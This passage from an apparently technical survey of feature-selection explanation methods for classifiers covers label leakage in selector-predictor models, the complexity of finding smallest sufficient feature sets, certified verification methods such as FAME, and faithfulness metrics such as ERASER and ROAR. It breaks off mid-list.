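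The problem is small with fewer features. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets of a dataset's 11 features and compared the models' AUROC with that of EVAL-X. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EVAL-X's AUROC was at most 0.027 lower than that of the separate models.

The 11-feature data also tested the lemma about switch features, because the sign of one feature decided which others affected the label. REAL-X kept this switch feature for every input in all three datasets. In theory the joint methods should never keep it, but they did for 24% to 62% of inputs. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to selecting a fixed number of features, which sometimes left room for the switch feature.

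Judging by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the wrong method. On one dataset, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.803 with its own predictor, compared with 0.782 for REAL-X, but under EVAL-X, INVASE had 0.740 and REAL-X had 0.774. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE on all three datasets. At worst, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the four methods to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then looked at the regions each method selected in 50 X-rays and ranked the methods by whether those regions were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

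The radiologists' clear preference shows which selections a doctor could use, but it doesn't show what information the predictor used. The methods could also select different amounts of the image, and a larger selection gives a radiologist more to interpret.

### What random masks leave open

Random masks prevent the predictor from learning a code based on position. But the selector still receives the whole input, so it can select values that point to an answer it has already computed.

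Suppose the selector for the toy classifier may keep only one feature, and the predictor gives the correct probability of the positive class for whatever value it receives. The selector keeps feature 1 for every input that has it, which gives a probability of 1, and for every negative input, which gives 0.25. For the two remaining positive inputs, which lack feature 1, it keeps feature 2, which gives 0.75. Every predicted class is correct, but always keeping feature 1 would give the right class for only 14 of the 16 inputs. The other two are classified correctly because the selector used the full input to identify them as positive and switched to feature 2.

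EVAL-X can miss this kind of leakage. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that were built using no information from the classifier except its predicted labels. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, these explanations scored 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough that the test did not flag them.

A stricter definition covers these cases. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a selector free of label leakage if

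P(y | x_S) = P(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for every possible selection. In the one-feature example, a value of 1 for feature 2 gives a 75% chance of the positive class, but learning that the selector chose feature 2 raises this to 100%. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, also use conditional dependence to define the extra predictive power that does not come from the values shown.

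Leakage can be even stronger if the explanation method uses the true label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a few features chosen this way can predict the label better than the full input does. A method that uses only the predicted label avoids this particular problem, because the prediction is computed from the input.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also define feature leakage, where the choice of S reveals something about the values of unselected features. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage if and only if the probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S.

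To test existing methods, they used ten yes-or-no features and the label

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)²

For a problem this small, they could closely approximate the lowest error that a selector can reach without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tabular data with built-in feature selection) all had errors below that limit, so all four leak. This includes REAL-X, even though its predictor never trains on its selector's masks. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten.

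Oosterhuis and colleagues propose an alternative, SUWR, that reveals features step by step. Each choice depends only on the values already revealed, and SUWR never hides a feature again after revealing it. For the toy classifier, it could reveal feature 1 and stop if that feature is present. Otherwise it would reveal feature 2, stop if that is absent, and reveal feature 3 if it is present. This procedure reveals 1.75 features on average, compared with 1.5 for the smallest sufficient sets.

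For the input (0, 1, 1, 0), this procedure returns {1, 2, 3} instead of {2, 3}. A selector that returned {2, 3} only when feature 1 was absent would reveal the value of feature 1 but nothing new about the label, which features 2 and 3 already determine. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that feature leakage implies label leakage when features and labels are correlated, but this example is a counterexample. Their full condition is therefore stricter than necessary for someone who only wants the smallest sufficient set.

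SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing, and it recognised one pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each. Its main drawback is that the selector must make its first choice before it has received any of the input. This could be a serious problem for photographs in which the object may be anywhere. Each further step also requires another run of the selector.

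### Hide&Seek's random replacements

Ellinson and colleagues change the removal rule instead. If every removed feature is set to 0, the predictor can usually detect which ones are missing. Hide&Seek uses a soft mask to mix each feature with a value drawn at random from the data, so a removed feature looks like an ordinary one. These random values guard against leakage, while the method's growing penalty makes joint training more stable.

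Ellinson and colleagues also proved a more general result about switch features when removed features have a fixed, recognisable value. Suppose the label depends on a feature only through which of several ranges its value falls in. The selector can drop the feature whenever its value lies in one range A, and the predictor can treat a missing value as meaning "in A". The prediction error stays the same, while the average penalty falls by λP(A). If A is the most common range, the explanation omits the feature at a rate of

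max P(Aₖ), taken over all the ranges Aₖ

If 70% of patients have normal troponin, for example, a selector could omit troponin from those patients' explanations without losing accuracy. Unlike the earlier lemma, this result holds even when rules share features.

The formula gives a rate that leakage can reach, but a trained network's rate may differ because training may never find the code, or another code may hide the feature more often. In Ellinson and colleagues' synthetic data, the switch feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the achievable omission rate is 50%. They trained each method 20 times on each of three datasets and counted how often it selected the switch feature. The median was about 51% for INVASE, 58% for L2X, and 100% for both Hide&Seek and REAL-X.

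INVASE's figure is very close to 50%, which suggests that it learned the code in the proof. But the rules in these datasets also use different sets of features, so by the earlier lemma a selector could omit the switch feature every time. INVASE came close to this in a separate test with correlated features. At a correlation of 0.1, it selected the switch feature for only about 6% of inputs, averaged over one run on each dataset.

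The credit card data from the previous section are a harder test because many features are strongly correlated. The table gives the median F1 score for finding the features that determine the artificial labels.

| What determines the label | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Squares of four features | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Mixed formula with four features | 100 | 99 | 69 |
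| Age decides: product or squares | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age decides: product or mixed formula | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age decides: squares or mixed formula | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE performs best on two of the problems without a switch feature, but Hide&Seek performs best on all three where age acts as a switch, as one would expect if leakage is INVASE's main weakness. However, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected on those three problems were irrelevant, so preventing leakage is not enough to produce an accurate explanation.

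### The limits of random replacement

Hide&Seek draws each replacement value independently, which ignores correlations between features. A customer's bills in consecutive months tend to be similar, so a bill taken from another customer may stand out. A predictor could learn to detect such mismatches and identify which features were replaced.

Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found no sign of it in their synthetic data. Even at a correlation of 0.9, Hide&Seek selected the switch feature for 99.4% of inputs. Images would be a harder test, because random values scattered across a plain background are easy to spot.

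In theory, drawing the replacements from their distribution given the selected values would remove the mismatches. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is then impossible if the mask contains only zeros and ones. But they treat the selected set as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after seeing the input.

Suppose one feature is a coin flip, 0 or 1, unrelated to the label. For positive inputs, the selector keeps the feature if it is 1 and redraws it at random if it is 0. For negative inputs, it does the opposite. The predictor then receives a 1 for 75% of positive inputs and 25% of negative ones, so it can predict the label with 75% accuracy from an irrelevant feature. The selector keeps this feature only half of the time. If removed features had a recognisable value and the two classes were equally common, the selector could transmit the label perfectly by keeping the feature only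 for positive inputs, which is also half of the time. Random replacement therefore weakens this kind of leakage considerably but doesn't rule it out.

Knockoffs are artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations between them. Ellinson and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantee for knockoffs also assumes that the selected set does not depend on the data. In their tests, knockoffs did no better than independent draws.

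### Could sufficient subset training leak?

SST, which trains one network to produce both a prediction and a mask, also learns from its own selections. It computes the mask from the full input, so the choice of features can depend on values that were not selected. SST's design therefore does not guarantee Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, and leakage is possible in principle. Leakage would not raise the accuracy of SST's main prediction, which uses the full input, but it could make the selected sets look more faithful than they are.

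When Bassan and colleagues trained SST on handwritten digits with random replacement, the selected sets averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and preserved 99.11% of predictions. This result looks suspicious because the choice of five pixels is more than enough to encode the predicted digit.

A simpler explanation is that the digit may have remained visible, because the random values stayed within a limited range, as Bassan and colleagues explain in their appendix. In that case, the network needed neither the five pixels nor a code. When all the other pixels were set to 0 instead, the same sets preserved only 8.16% of predictions, which suggests that the selected pixels did not identify the digit on their own. Leakage is still possible under the original removal rule, because the network had not trained on images with so many pixels set to 0 and might have failed to recognise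 its own code.

Leakage is a more plausible concern when SST uses a fixed replacement, such as black pixels or a mask token, because much of the mask's shape is then visible to the network. With black pixels, SST kept 23.69% of each digit image, about 186 pixels, which is enough to show a recognisable digit but also enough to encode the answer in the choice of pixels.

The training procedure may limit the risk. The formula for SST's loss suggests that the hard threshold blocks the gradient. If so, the faithfulness term cannot train the mask output to encode the class. The network could still learn to use any correlation that happens to exist between the mask's shape and the class.

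SST's design therefore suggests leakage, but the published faithfulness scores can't confirm or rule it out. One test would be to train a separate predictor on random masks with the same replacement values, as EVAL-X does, and give it the features that SST selected. Another would be to apply the mask for a 3 to an image of an 8, fill in the unselected pixels as in training, and see whether the prediction changes to 3.

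## Can the smallest sufficient set be found and proved?

SST and the other trained selectors produce a small set in one pass, but their training does not prove that the set is sufficient or that no smaller set would be. To prove sufficiency, one has to cover every completion that the removal rule allows. To prove that the set is the smallest, one also has to show that every smaller set is insufficient. How hard these proofs are depends on the removal rule.

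### How hard is the search?

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so the problem becomes whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists for a given network, input and number k. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows polynomially with the problem size n, as n³ does, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. The class P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. That would mean P = NP, which few researchers expect.

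With a fixed baseline, one run of the network can check whether a given set is sufficient, so the set itself serves as a short proof that a sufficient set of that size exists. Bassan and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most a given size is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units.

Under random replacement, even checking a single set is hard, because it requires finding the share of all completions that keep the predicted class. Questions about whether such a share exceeds a threshold belong to the complexity class PP. The class NP^PP contains the questions that can be answered by guessing a solution and checking it with a device that solves PP questions instantly. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the NP part to the number of candidate sets and the PP part to the difficulty of checking each one.

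Under worst-case replacement, the question is whether fixing some set of features keeps the predicted class the same for every completion. Questions of this form, which ask whether some choice works against every possible response, belong to the complexity class Σ₂^P. With continuous inputs there are infinitely many completions, but a counterexample can be specified by which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear and a matching input is easy to find.

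| Removal rule | What checking one set involves | Finding the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One run of the network | NP-complete |
| Random replacement | Measuring the share of completions that keep the class | NP^PP-hard |
| Worst-case replacement | Ruling out every completion that changes the class | Σ₂^P-complete |

"Hard" here means at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" means the problem also belongs to the class. Wäldchen and colleagues had proved the result for random replacement with yes-or-no inputs, and Bassan and colleagues extended it to networks with any discrete or continuous inputs.

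### A rough answer is hard too

Macdonald and colleagues proved that, under random replacement, it is NP-hard to find a set guaranteed to be at most, say, ten times as large as the smallest, or even to meet much weaker guarantees. Their proof starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true.

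Suppose the formula has 10 variables and a set of features must preserve the class in 90% of random completions. We build a classifier with seven yes-or-no features for each variable, plus a block of 1,000,000 other features. The classifier treats a variable as true only if all seven of its features are 1. It predicts the positive class if these values make the formula true, or if every feature in the large block is 1. The input to explain is all 1s, so its class is positive.

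If some choice of values satisfies the formula, we keep the features of the variables that are true in it, at most 70 in total. Each of the other variables is true only if seven random values are all 1, which has a probability of 1 in 128. All of them are therefore false at least 92% of the time, which makes the formula true and the set sufficient. If nothing satisfies the formula, only the large block can produce a positive prediction. Leaving out even one of its features lowers the probability of that prediction to 50%, so the smallest sufficient set has 1,000,000 features.

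An algorithm that always came within a factor of 10,000 of the smallest size would tell these cases apart, because it would return at most 700,000 features in the first case. It would therefore solve satisfiability. The large block can also grow with the size of the formula. This gives the general result that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of

d^(1−α)

for any α between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features. Listing every feature already guarantees a factor of d, so no fast method can promise much more than that. Bassan and colleagues proved the same bound for a fixed baseline. For worst-case replacement they proved that even a factor of n^(1/2−ε), where n is the number of features, is Σ₂^P-hard.

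Wäldchen and colleagues also studied an easier version of the problem, in which the algorithm may give either answer when the probability is close to the threshold. Random sampling can then check a set reliably, but approximating the size of the smallest sufficient set is just as hard as before, so the main obstacle is the number of candidate sets rather than the precision of each check.

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast for every network and input, but a network trained on photographs may be much easier to explain than a classifier built around a logical formula. Bassan and colleagues note that the results do not directly limit the running time of heuristics. Brute force can solve small problems. A table with 20 columns has about a million subsets of columns, and a computer that runs the classifier 1,000 times a second could test them all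 against a fixed baseline in under 18 minutes. But nobody has shown that trained networks are easy to explain in general, so a small set from a heuristic comes with no proof that it is close to the smallest.

### Deleting one feature at a time

Most certified methods aim for a subset-minimal set instead. They use the deletion algorithm introduced earlier, which drops one feature at a time and restores it if the prediction can then change.

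The table shows this procedure applied to the four-feature classifier when each dropped feature may be 0 or 1. Each entry gives the dropped features and the lowest score any completion can reach.

| Step | Trying 1, 2, 3, 4 | Trying 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Without 1: 1, drop it | Without 4: 3.5, drop it |
| Second | Without 1 and 2: −1, restore 2 | Without 4 and 3: 2.5, drop it |
| Third | Without 1 and 3: 0, restore 3 | Without 4, 3 and 2: 0.5, drop it |
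| Fourth | Without 1 and 4: 0.5, drop it | Without any feature: −2.5, restore 1 |
| Result | {2, 3} | {1} |

Under worst-case replacement, one pass through the features is enough to find a subset-minimal set. If dropping feature 2 allows the prediction to change at the second step, it will still do so after the algorithm has dropped more features, so the algorithm doesn't need to try feature 2 again.

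The result depends on the order of the features, so methods commonly start with those to which the network is least sensitive. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### How a verifier checks a set

The toy classifier's lowest score is a simple sum, but for a network, a verifier has to prove that no allowed input gives another class a higher score. The verifier begins by calculating bounds on every unit, layer by layer.

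For example, a network's score might be 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so the score is at least 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. This bound does not prove that the class is stable, because it treats the two terms as if they could reach their lowest values together. The verifier can then split the problem by the sign of x. If x is at least 0, ReLU(x) equals x and the score is exactly 0.5. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the score is above 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, which proves that the class is stable.

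Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so exact verification quickly becomes slow. Tighter bounds reduce the need to split into cases. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each unit by linear functions of the input. Here it could use ReLU(x) ≥ x to prove a minimum score of 0.5 without splitting. In larger networks, though, gaps remain between the bounds and the true values.

A check can also run out of time. The deletion algorithm must then keep the feature, because dropping it has not been proved safe. The final set is still sufficient, but it may not be subset-minimal.

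### FAME

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, uses bounds to drop many features at once. Checking each feature separately cannot justify dropping them together. In the toy classifier, either feature 1 or feature 2 can safely be dropped alone, but dropping both allows the score to fall to −1.

FAME instead uses linear bounds to calculate how much each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead, and adds up these reductions. In the toy classifier, the lead is 4 and the reductions are 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Dropping the features with the smallest reductions first removes 4, 3 and 2 for a total of 3.5, which is below the lead and leaves {1}. With more than two classes, the total must stay below the lead over each rival class, and finding the largest batch of features to drop becomes NP-hard. A greedy method left six to nine more pixels in the explanation than an exact solver did, but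 took about a tenth of the time.

The bounds become loose when many features can vary together. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a few can vary at once, drops a batch of features, recalculates the bounds and repeats. It then tests the remaining features individually. The resulting set is certainly sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to these bounds, so an exact verifier might still remove some features. An optional last stage uses VeriX+, an earlier deletion method with such a verifier, to make the set subset-minimal.

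Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), using a laptop-class processor. Unselected pixels could change by up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. Each cell gives the average number of pixels kept, followed by the time in seconds.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 / 13.9 | 225 / 8.8 | 224 / 13.7 |
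| Digits, convolutional | 160 / 56.7 | 122 / 5.6 | 114 / 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 / 56.2 | 333 / 5.3 | 333 / 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 / 185.0 | 322 / 7.4 | 322 / 138.1 |

The first and last columns both contain subset-minimal sets for the same networks and ranges, but on the convolutional digit network one method's sets are about 40% larger than the other's. Subset-minimality therefore guarantees little about size, and even the smaller sets may be much larger than the smallest sufficient set.

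FAME's sets are larger than those of VeriX+ on the fully connected sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. FAME's sets there averaged 243 pixels after a single round and 333 after repeated rounds. More rounds should only remove pixels, so the two averages may cover different images.

FAME also produced certified sets for ResNet-2B, a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, for which exact methods are impractical. This network is still far smaller than the image classifiers that most of the search methods in earlier sections can handle.

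### Reusing failed searches

A deletion search sends the verifier many similar queries, and verifiers normally start each one from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse part of the work from earlier queries in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. When the verifier finds that no counterexample exists with, for example, unit 5 on and unit 9 off, it stores this combination as a conflict. If the next query allows fewer pixels to vary, the conflict still holds and the verifier can skip that combination.

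The search can reuse stored conflicts only when the next question is stricter. If it fails to free a batch of pixels, it next tries part of that batch, and the conflicts remain valid. If it succeeds, it then frees more pixels, and the conflicts may no longer hold because a previously impossible case could become possible.

Reusing conflicts improved explanations only slightly. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that the method could reuse. On those 70, the average set found within the time limit shrank from 849 to 844 features. The verifier stored about 92 conflicts per image but used them only about twice. The method reached small sets sooner, but its headline 1.9-fold speed-up comes from a different task, in which the verifier splits a difficult input range into smaller pieces.

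### Additive networks

FAME only bounds each feature's effect on the output, because in most networks that effect depends on the other features. In a neural additive model, where each feature has its own small network and the outputs are added, the effects can be computed exactly. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses these exact effects to find a smallest sufficient set.

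For each feature, the method calculates how far that feature's output can fall within the allowed range. If a sufficient set includes one feature and omits another whose output can fall further, swapping the two keeps the set sufficient. Some smallest sufficient set therefore consists of the features whose outputs can fall furthest.

The method needs only the order of these falls, so a verifier narrows the bounds on each one-feature network just until the intervals no longer overlap. It can process all the features in parallel. The method then runs a binary search on the sorted list to find how many features to keep. With 24 features, this takes about five checks of the full model, whereas the deletion algorithm takes 24.

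The table compares the method with deletion in the data's original order and with deletion in order of sensitivity. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the time in seconds.

| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, original order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 / 36 | 16.6 / 635 | 16.3 / 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 / 133 | 12.4 / 474 | 3.8 / 408 |
| Home loans (HELOC) | 5.6 / 318 | 15.6 / 146 | 9.5 / 250 |

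Sorting made the method slower than deletion on the loan data. On the credit data, deletion by sensitivity came very close to the smallest size, but confirming this required the exact method.

Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per feature cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds and gave even shorter sets. But the verifier could confirm only 31% of these sets on the credit data and 25% on the loan data. Sampling can miss the lowest point of a curve, and a small error matters because the search drops as many features as the estimated margin allows.

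Additive models cannot represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that once interactions are added, finding the smallest sufficient set is again Σ₂^P-hard, even if each term in the sum involves at most a fixed number of features. They offer two ways to avoid this difficulty.

The first is a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a dropped feature may take a different value in each term that uses it. Suppose one term gives −2 when a dropped feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another gives 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. If both terms use the same value, their total is always 1, so the predicted class does not change. If they can use different values, the total can be −4, so the set fails the stricter test. Any set that passes is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense may exist. This method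 gave smaller average sets than both versions of deletion on only four of nine tabular datasets.

The second way limits which features can interact. If the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups, the method can treat each group as a unit and find a smallest set under the ordinary definition. Its sets had the lowest average size on all nine datasets. On the loan data, they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for deletion, and took 12 minutes to find instead of about 50. Limiting the interactions lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points compared with a model that let every pair of features interact. These results are encouraging for tables, but pixels in a photograph are unlikely to fall into such groups.

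### Minimal sets from queries alone

Other methods run the model without a verifier. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program. It applies this technique to a network's internal units and removes a unit by setting it to zero. In convolutional networks the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and in vision transformers they are the tokens that represent image patches.

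The search removes large groups first and smaller ones later. If the prediction depends on units 2 and 4 out of eight, the search discards units 5 to 8 together, then unit 1, then unit 3. It stops when removing any single remaining unit would change the class. Khadka and colleagues call such a set 1-minimal. This is weaker than subset-minimality because, with a fixed baseline, removing two units together may still preserve the class.

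For networks whose last layer adds up the units' contributions, DD-CAM tests each unit only once. Khadka and colleagues say this gives the same guarantee, but the guarantee can fail when a unit lowers the predicted class's score. Suppose three units contribute 2, 2 and −2, and the score also includes a constant of −1. Removing either positive unit first would lower the score from 1 to −1 and change the prediction, so the search keeps both. It then removes the negative unit and stops. Either positive unit alone would now give a score of 1, so the set is not 1-minimal, which a second pass would detect.

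On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's heatmaps had an overlap of 0.263 with radiologists' boxes, compared with 0.181 for the best of seven similar methods. On ImageNet, it took less than two seconds per image. But DD-CAM minimizes the set of internal units, which doesn't guarantee a minimal set of pixels, because a feature map covers the whole image and each of its values depends on many pixels. In the transformers, DD-CAM also always keeps the token that gathers information for the final classification. That token has already passed through all but the last block, so it may carry most of the evidence for the class before any patch is selected.

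*MiSS* divides each three-dimensional point cloud into 16 or 40 regions and replaces the removed ones with randomly chosen pieces of training objects. A logic solver proposes a set of regions to keep, and a statistical test draws random completions until it can establish with enough confidence whether the share that keeps the predicted class is above or below the threshold. If the test is still undecided at its sampling limit, MiSS uses the observed share.

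When a set fails, MiSS also excludes all its subsets. If the search finishes, this proves that the best set found is the smallest, provided that adding regions never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The toy classifier with a fifth feature of weight −1 breaks this assumption. Keeping {1} preserves the class in 14 of 16 random completions, or 87.5%, while keeping {1, 5} preserves it in 75%. With a threshold of 80%, rejecting {1, 5} would wrongly exclude {1}. MiSS tests single regions first, so it would find {1} before testing {1, 5}, but it can still wrongly exclude larger sets this way.

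The proof also assumes that every test result is correct, but statistical tests are sometimes wrong, and one false rejection can exclude many good sets. If the time limit ends the search early, the set is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest. This may matter little in practice, because the first sufficient set that MiSS found kept the class about as reliably as its final answer and often took much less time to find.

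### The Sparse Explanation Value

Finding a smallest set exactly can be easy when the answer is very short. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this for tabular data with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). SEV compares a person with a reference made of typical values, such as each column's average or median. The reference is fixed and should receive the opposite prediction.

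SEV has two versions. SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the person's values that must be copied into the reference to produce the person's prediction, so it is the size of a smallest sufficient set. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the person's values that must be replaced with reference values to reverse the prediction. With a reference of all zeros, the toy input has an SEV⁺ of 1, because copying feature 1 is enough, and an SEV⁻ of 2, because replacing features 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, reverses the prediction.

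In one example, the reference applicant has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000, and the model rates this applicant as low risk. The person whose rating is being explained rents, finished high school and wants more than $10,000. Changing only the reference's loan amount produces a high-risk rating, so SEV⁺ is 1. Lowering only this person's loan amount does not reverse the rating, so SEV⁻ is 2. A restricted version of SEV⁻ leaves out features that an applicant cannot change, such as age.

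The search tries each feature alone, then every pair, and so on, so the first set that works is guaranteed to be a smallest one. With 20 features, checking all sets of up to three takes 1,350 runs of the model, compared with more than a million for all subsets. Sun and colleagues found that SEV was already low for most common types of model, including neural networks, and that the search usually took milliseconds.

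They also trained models to have lower SEV. For a linear model with weights βⱼ and a score of g at the reference, the distance that feature j alone must move to reach the decision boundary is

|g/βⱼ|

In the toy classifier these distances are 0.83, 1.25, 2.5 and 5, so feature 1 is the only feature that can be moved from 0 to 1 on its own to reach the boundary. If the data are spread evenly, the share of cases that need two or more features is proportional to the product of the distances. Training therefore adds a term to reduce the logarithm of this product. Related terms work for boosted trees and neural networks, and Sun and colleagues report shorter explanations with no loss of accuracy.

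However, the shorter explanations come from changing the model. Moving the boundary closer to the reference is one way to shrink all the distances, but it also leaves a typical applicant nearer to a high-risk rating. Anyone using this method should check how the model treats people close to the reference, as well as its overall accuracy.

### A tiny certified set may leave the image intact

As with SST's tiny sets, a certified set of pixels may not be enough on its own to recognise the image, because the other pixels can vary only within a limited range. At SST's range of 0.12, a white stroke of value 1 can fall only to 0.88 and a black background can rise only to 0.12, so a digit stays readable even if every unselected pixel changes by the full amount. FAME's range for traffic signs, 0.01, is two or three of the 255 steps in a standard image.

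Such a set shows where small changes could still affect the prediction, rather than the evidence for the class. FAME's averages leave out images for which the empty set is sufficient, but Refaeli and colleagues' results seem to include such cases. On breast cancer data with 30 features and a range of 0.1, their smallest sets averaged 1.6% of the features, or about half a feature, so more than half the sets must have been empty.

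Letting the unselected features vary over a wider range makes the sets much larger. When Elsaleh and colleagues let unselected traffic-sign pixels take any value, their sets averaged about 844 features, compared with 322 for FAME on a similar network with a range of 0.01. The comparison is rough because the 844 comes from 70 difficult images under a time limit. Only the larger sets support the claim that the selected pixels are enough to keep the prediction whatever the rest of the image contains.

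## Does keeping the prediction make an explanation faithful?

A verifier's proof that a set of features is enough to keep the predicted class does not show that the classifier relied on those features when it processed the whole input, which is what faithfulness requires. The toy input has two sufficient sets with no feature in common, {1} and {2, 3}, and a verifier could certify either one. Researchers have therefore tried to measure faithfulness more directly, but nearly all of their tests also remove features and record how the output changes, so they share many of the explanations' weaknesses.

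### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. They also proposed two scores for an explanation, both based on the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted:

sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the explanation

comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability with the explanation removed

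A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the predicted class's probability drops little when only the selected features are kept, and a high comprehensiveness score. The table gives both scores for the toy input, with removed features set to 0.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 0.36 | 0.25 |
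| {1, 2} | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| {4} | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The scores show that feature 4 is a poor explanation, but they don't favor {1} over {2, 3}. They also tend to improve as a set grows, so comparing two methods is fair only if their explanations are the same size. DeYoung and colleagues therefore rank the words and average each score over explanations made of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

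On film reviews, LIME's ranking had a sufficiency of 0.093 and a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 for a random ranking. Attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the passages people marked, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.129. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between convincing and faithful explanations. DeYoung and colleagues did not apply sufficiency and comprehensiveness to models with a selector and a predictor because they regarded such models as faithful by construction, but leakage means that this assumption overstates the models' faithfulness.

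Carter and colleagues compared their method with LIME and integrated gradients on beer reviews. When the other two methods could keep only as many words as theirs, the network's score often fell below the required threshold. To reach the threshold, LIME and integrated gradients needed considerably more words. This is partly expected, because only Carter and colleagues' search tests the words together. The 2026 comparison of SEAMS with extremal perturbations also used explanations of equal size, though its removal rule favoured SEAMS.

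Insertion and deletion curves evaluate a ranking of features without fixing the number of features to keep. An insertion curve, like the one used to test P2P, plots the class probability as features are added to an empty input, most important first. A deletion curve plots the probability as features are removed from the full input in the same order. A good ranking makes the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early.

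For the toy input, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives an average probability of 0.72 on the insertion curve and 0.44 on the deletion curve. The order 2, 3, 1, 4 gives 0.61 and 0.56. Starting with feature 1 scores better on both curves because that feature has the largest weight and changes the output most in a single step, but {2, 3} is still just as sufficient.

### What a single compact set hides

Suppose feature 1 is a loan applicant's income and features 2 and 3 are age and postcode. The explanation {1} is correct in that income alone is enough for approval. But the applicant may wrongly conclude that a lower income would have led to rejection, when age and postcode would still have secured the loan. An auditor who reads only {1} would also miss that the classifier can approve an applicant on age and postcode alone.

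If an explanation is sufficient but has a low comprehensiveness score, meaning that removing it barely changes the output, the rest of the input must contain other evidence for the same class. One can then report several sets of features, as Carter and colleagues do by masking each set before searching for the next.

The procedure's sets never overlap, which keeps the search fast and the list short but leaves out some alternatives. If a classifier needs feature 1 together with either feature 2 or feature 3, both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are sufficient. After the procedure finds and masks {1, 2}, feature 3 is not sufficient alone, so the reader never learns that it could have replaced feature 2.

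### Retraining after removal

All these scores assume that a drop in probability comes from lost evidence. The drop could also occur because inputs with missing parts are usually out of distribution.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered images classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for one trained and tested on unaltered images. Most of the information was still in the altered images, but the network trained on unaltered ones could not use it.

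Their proposed test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
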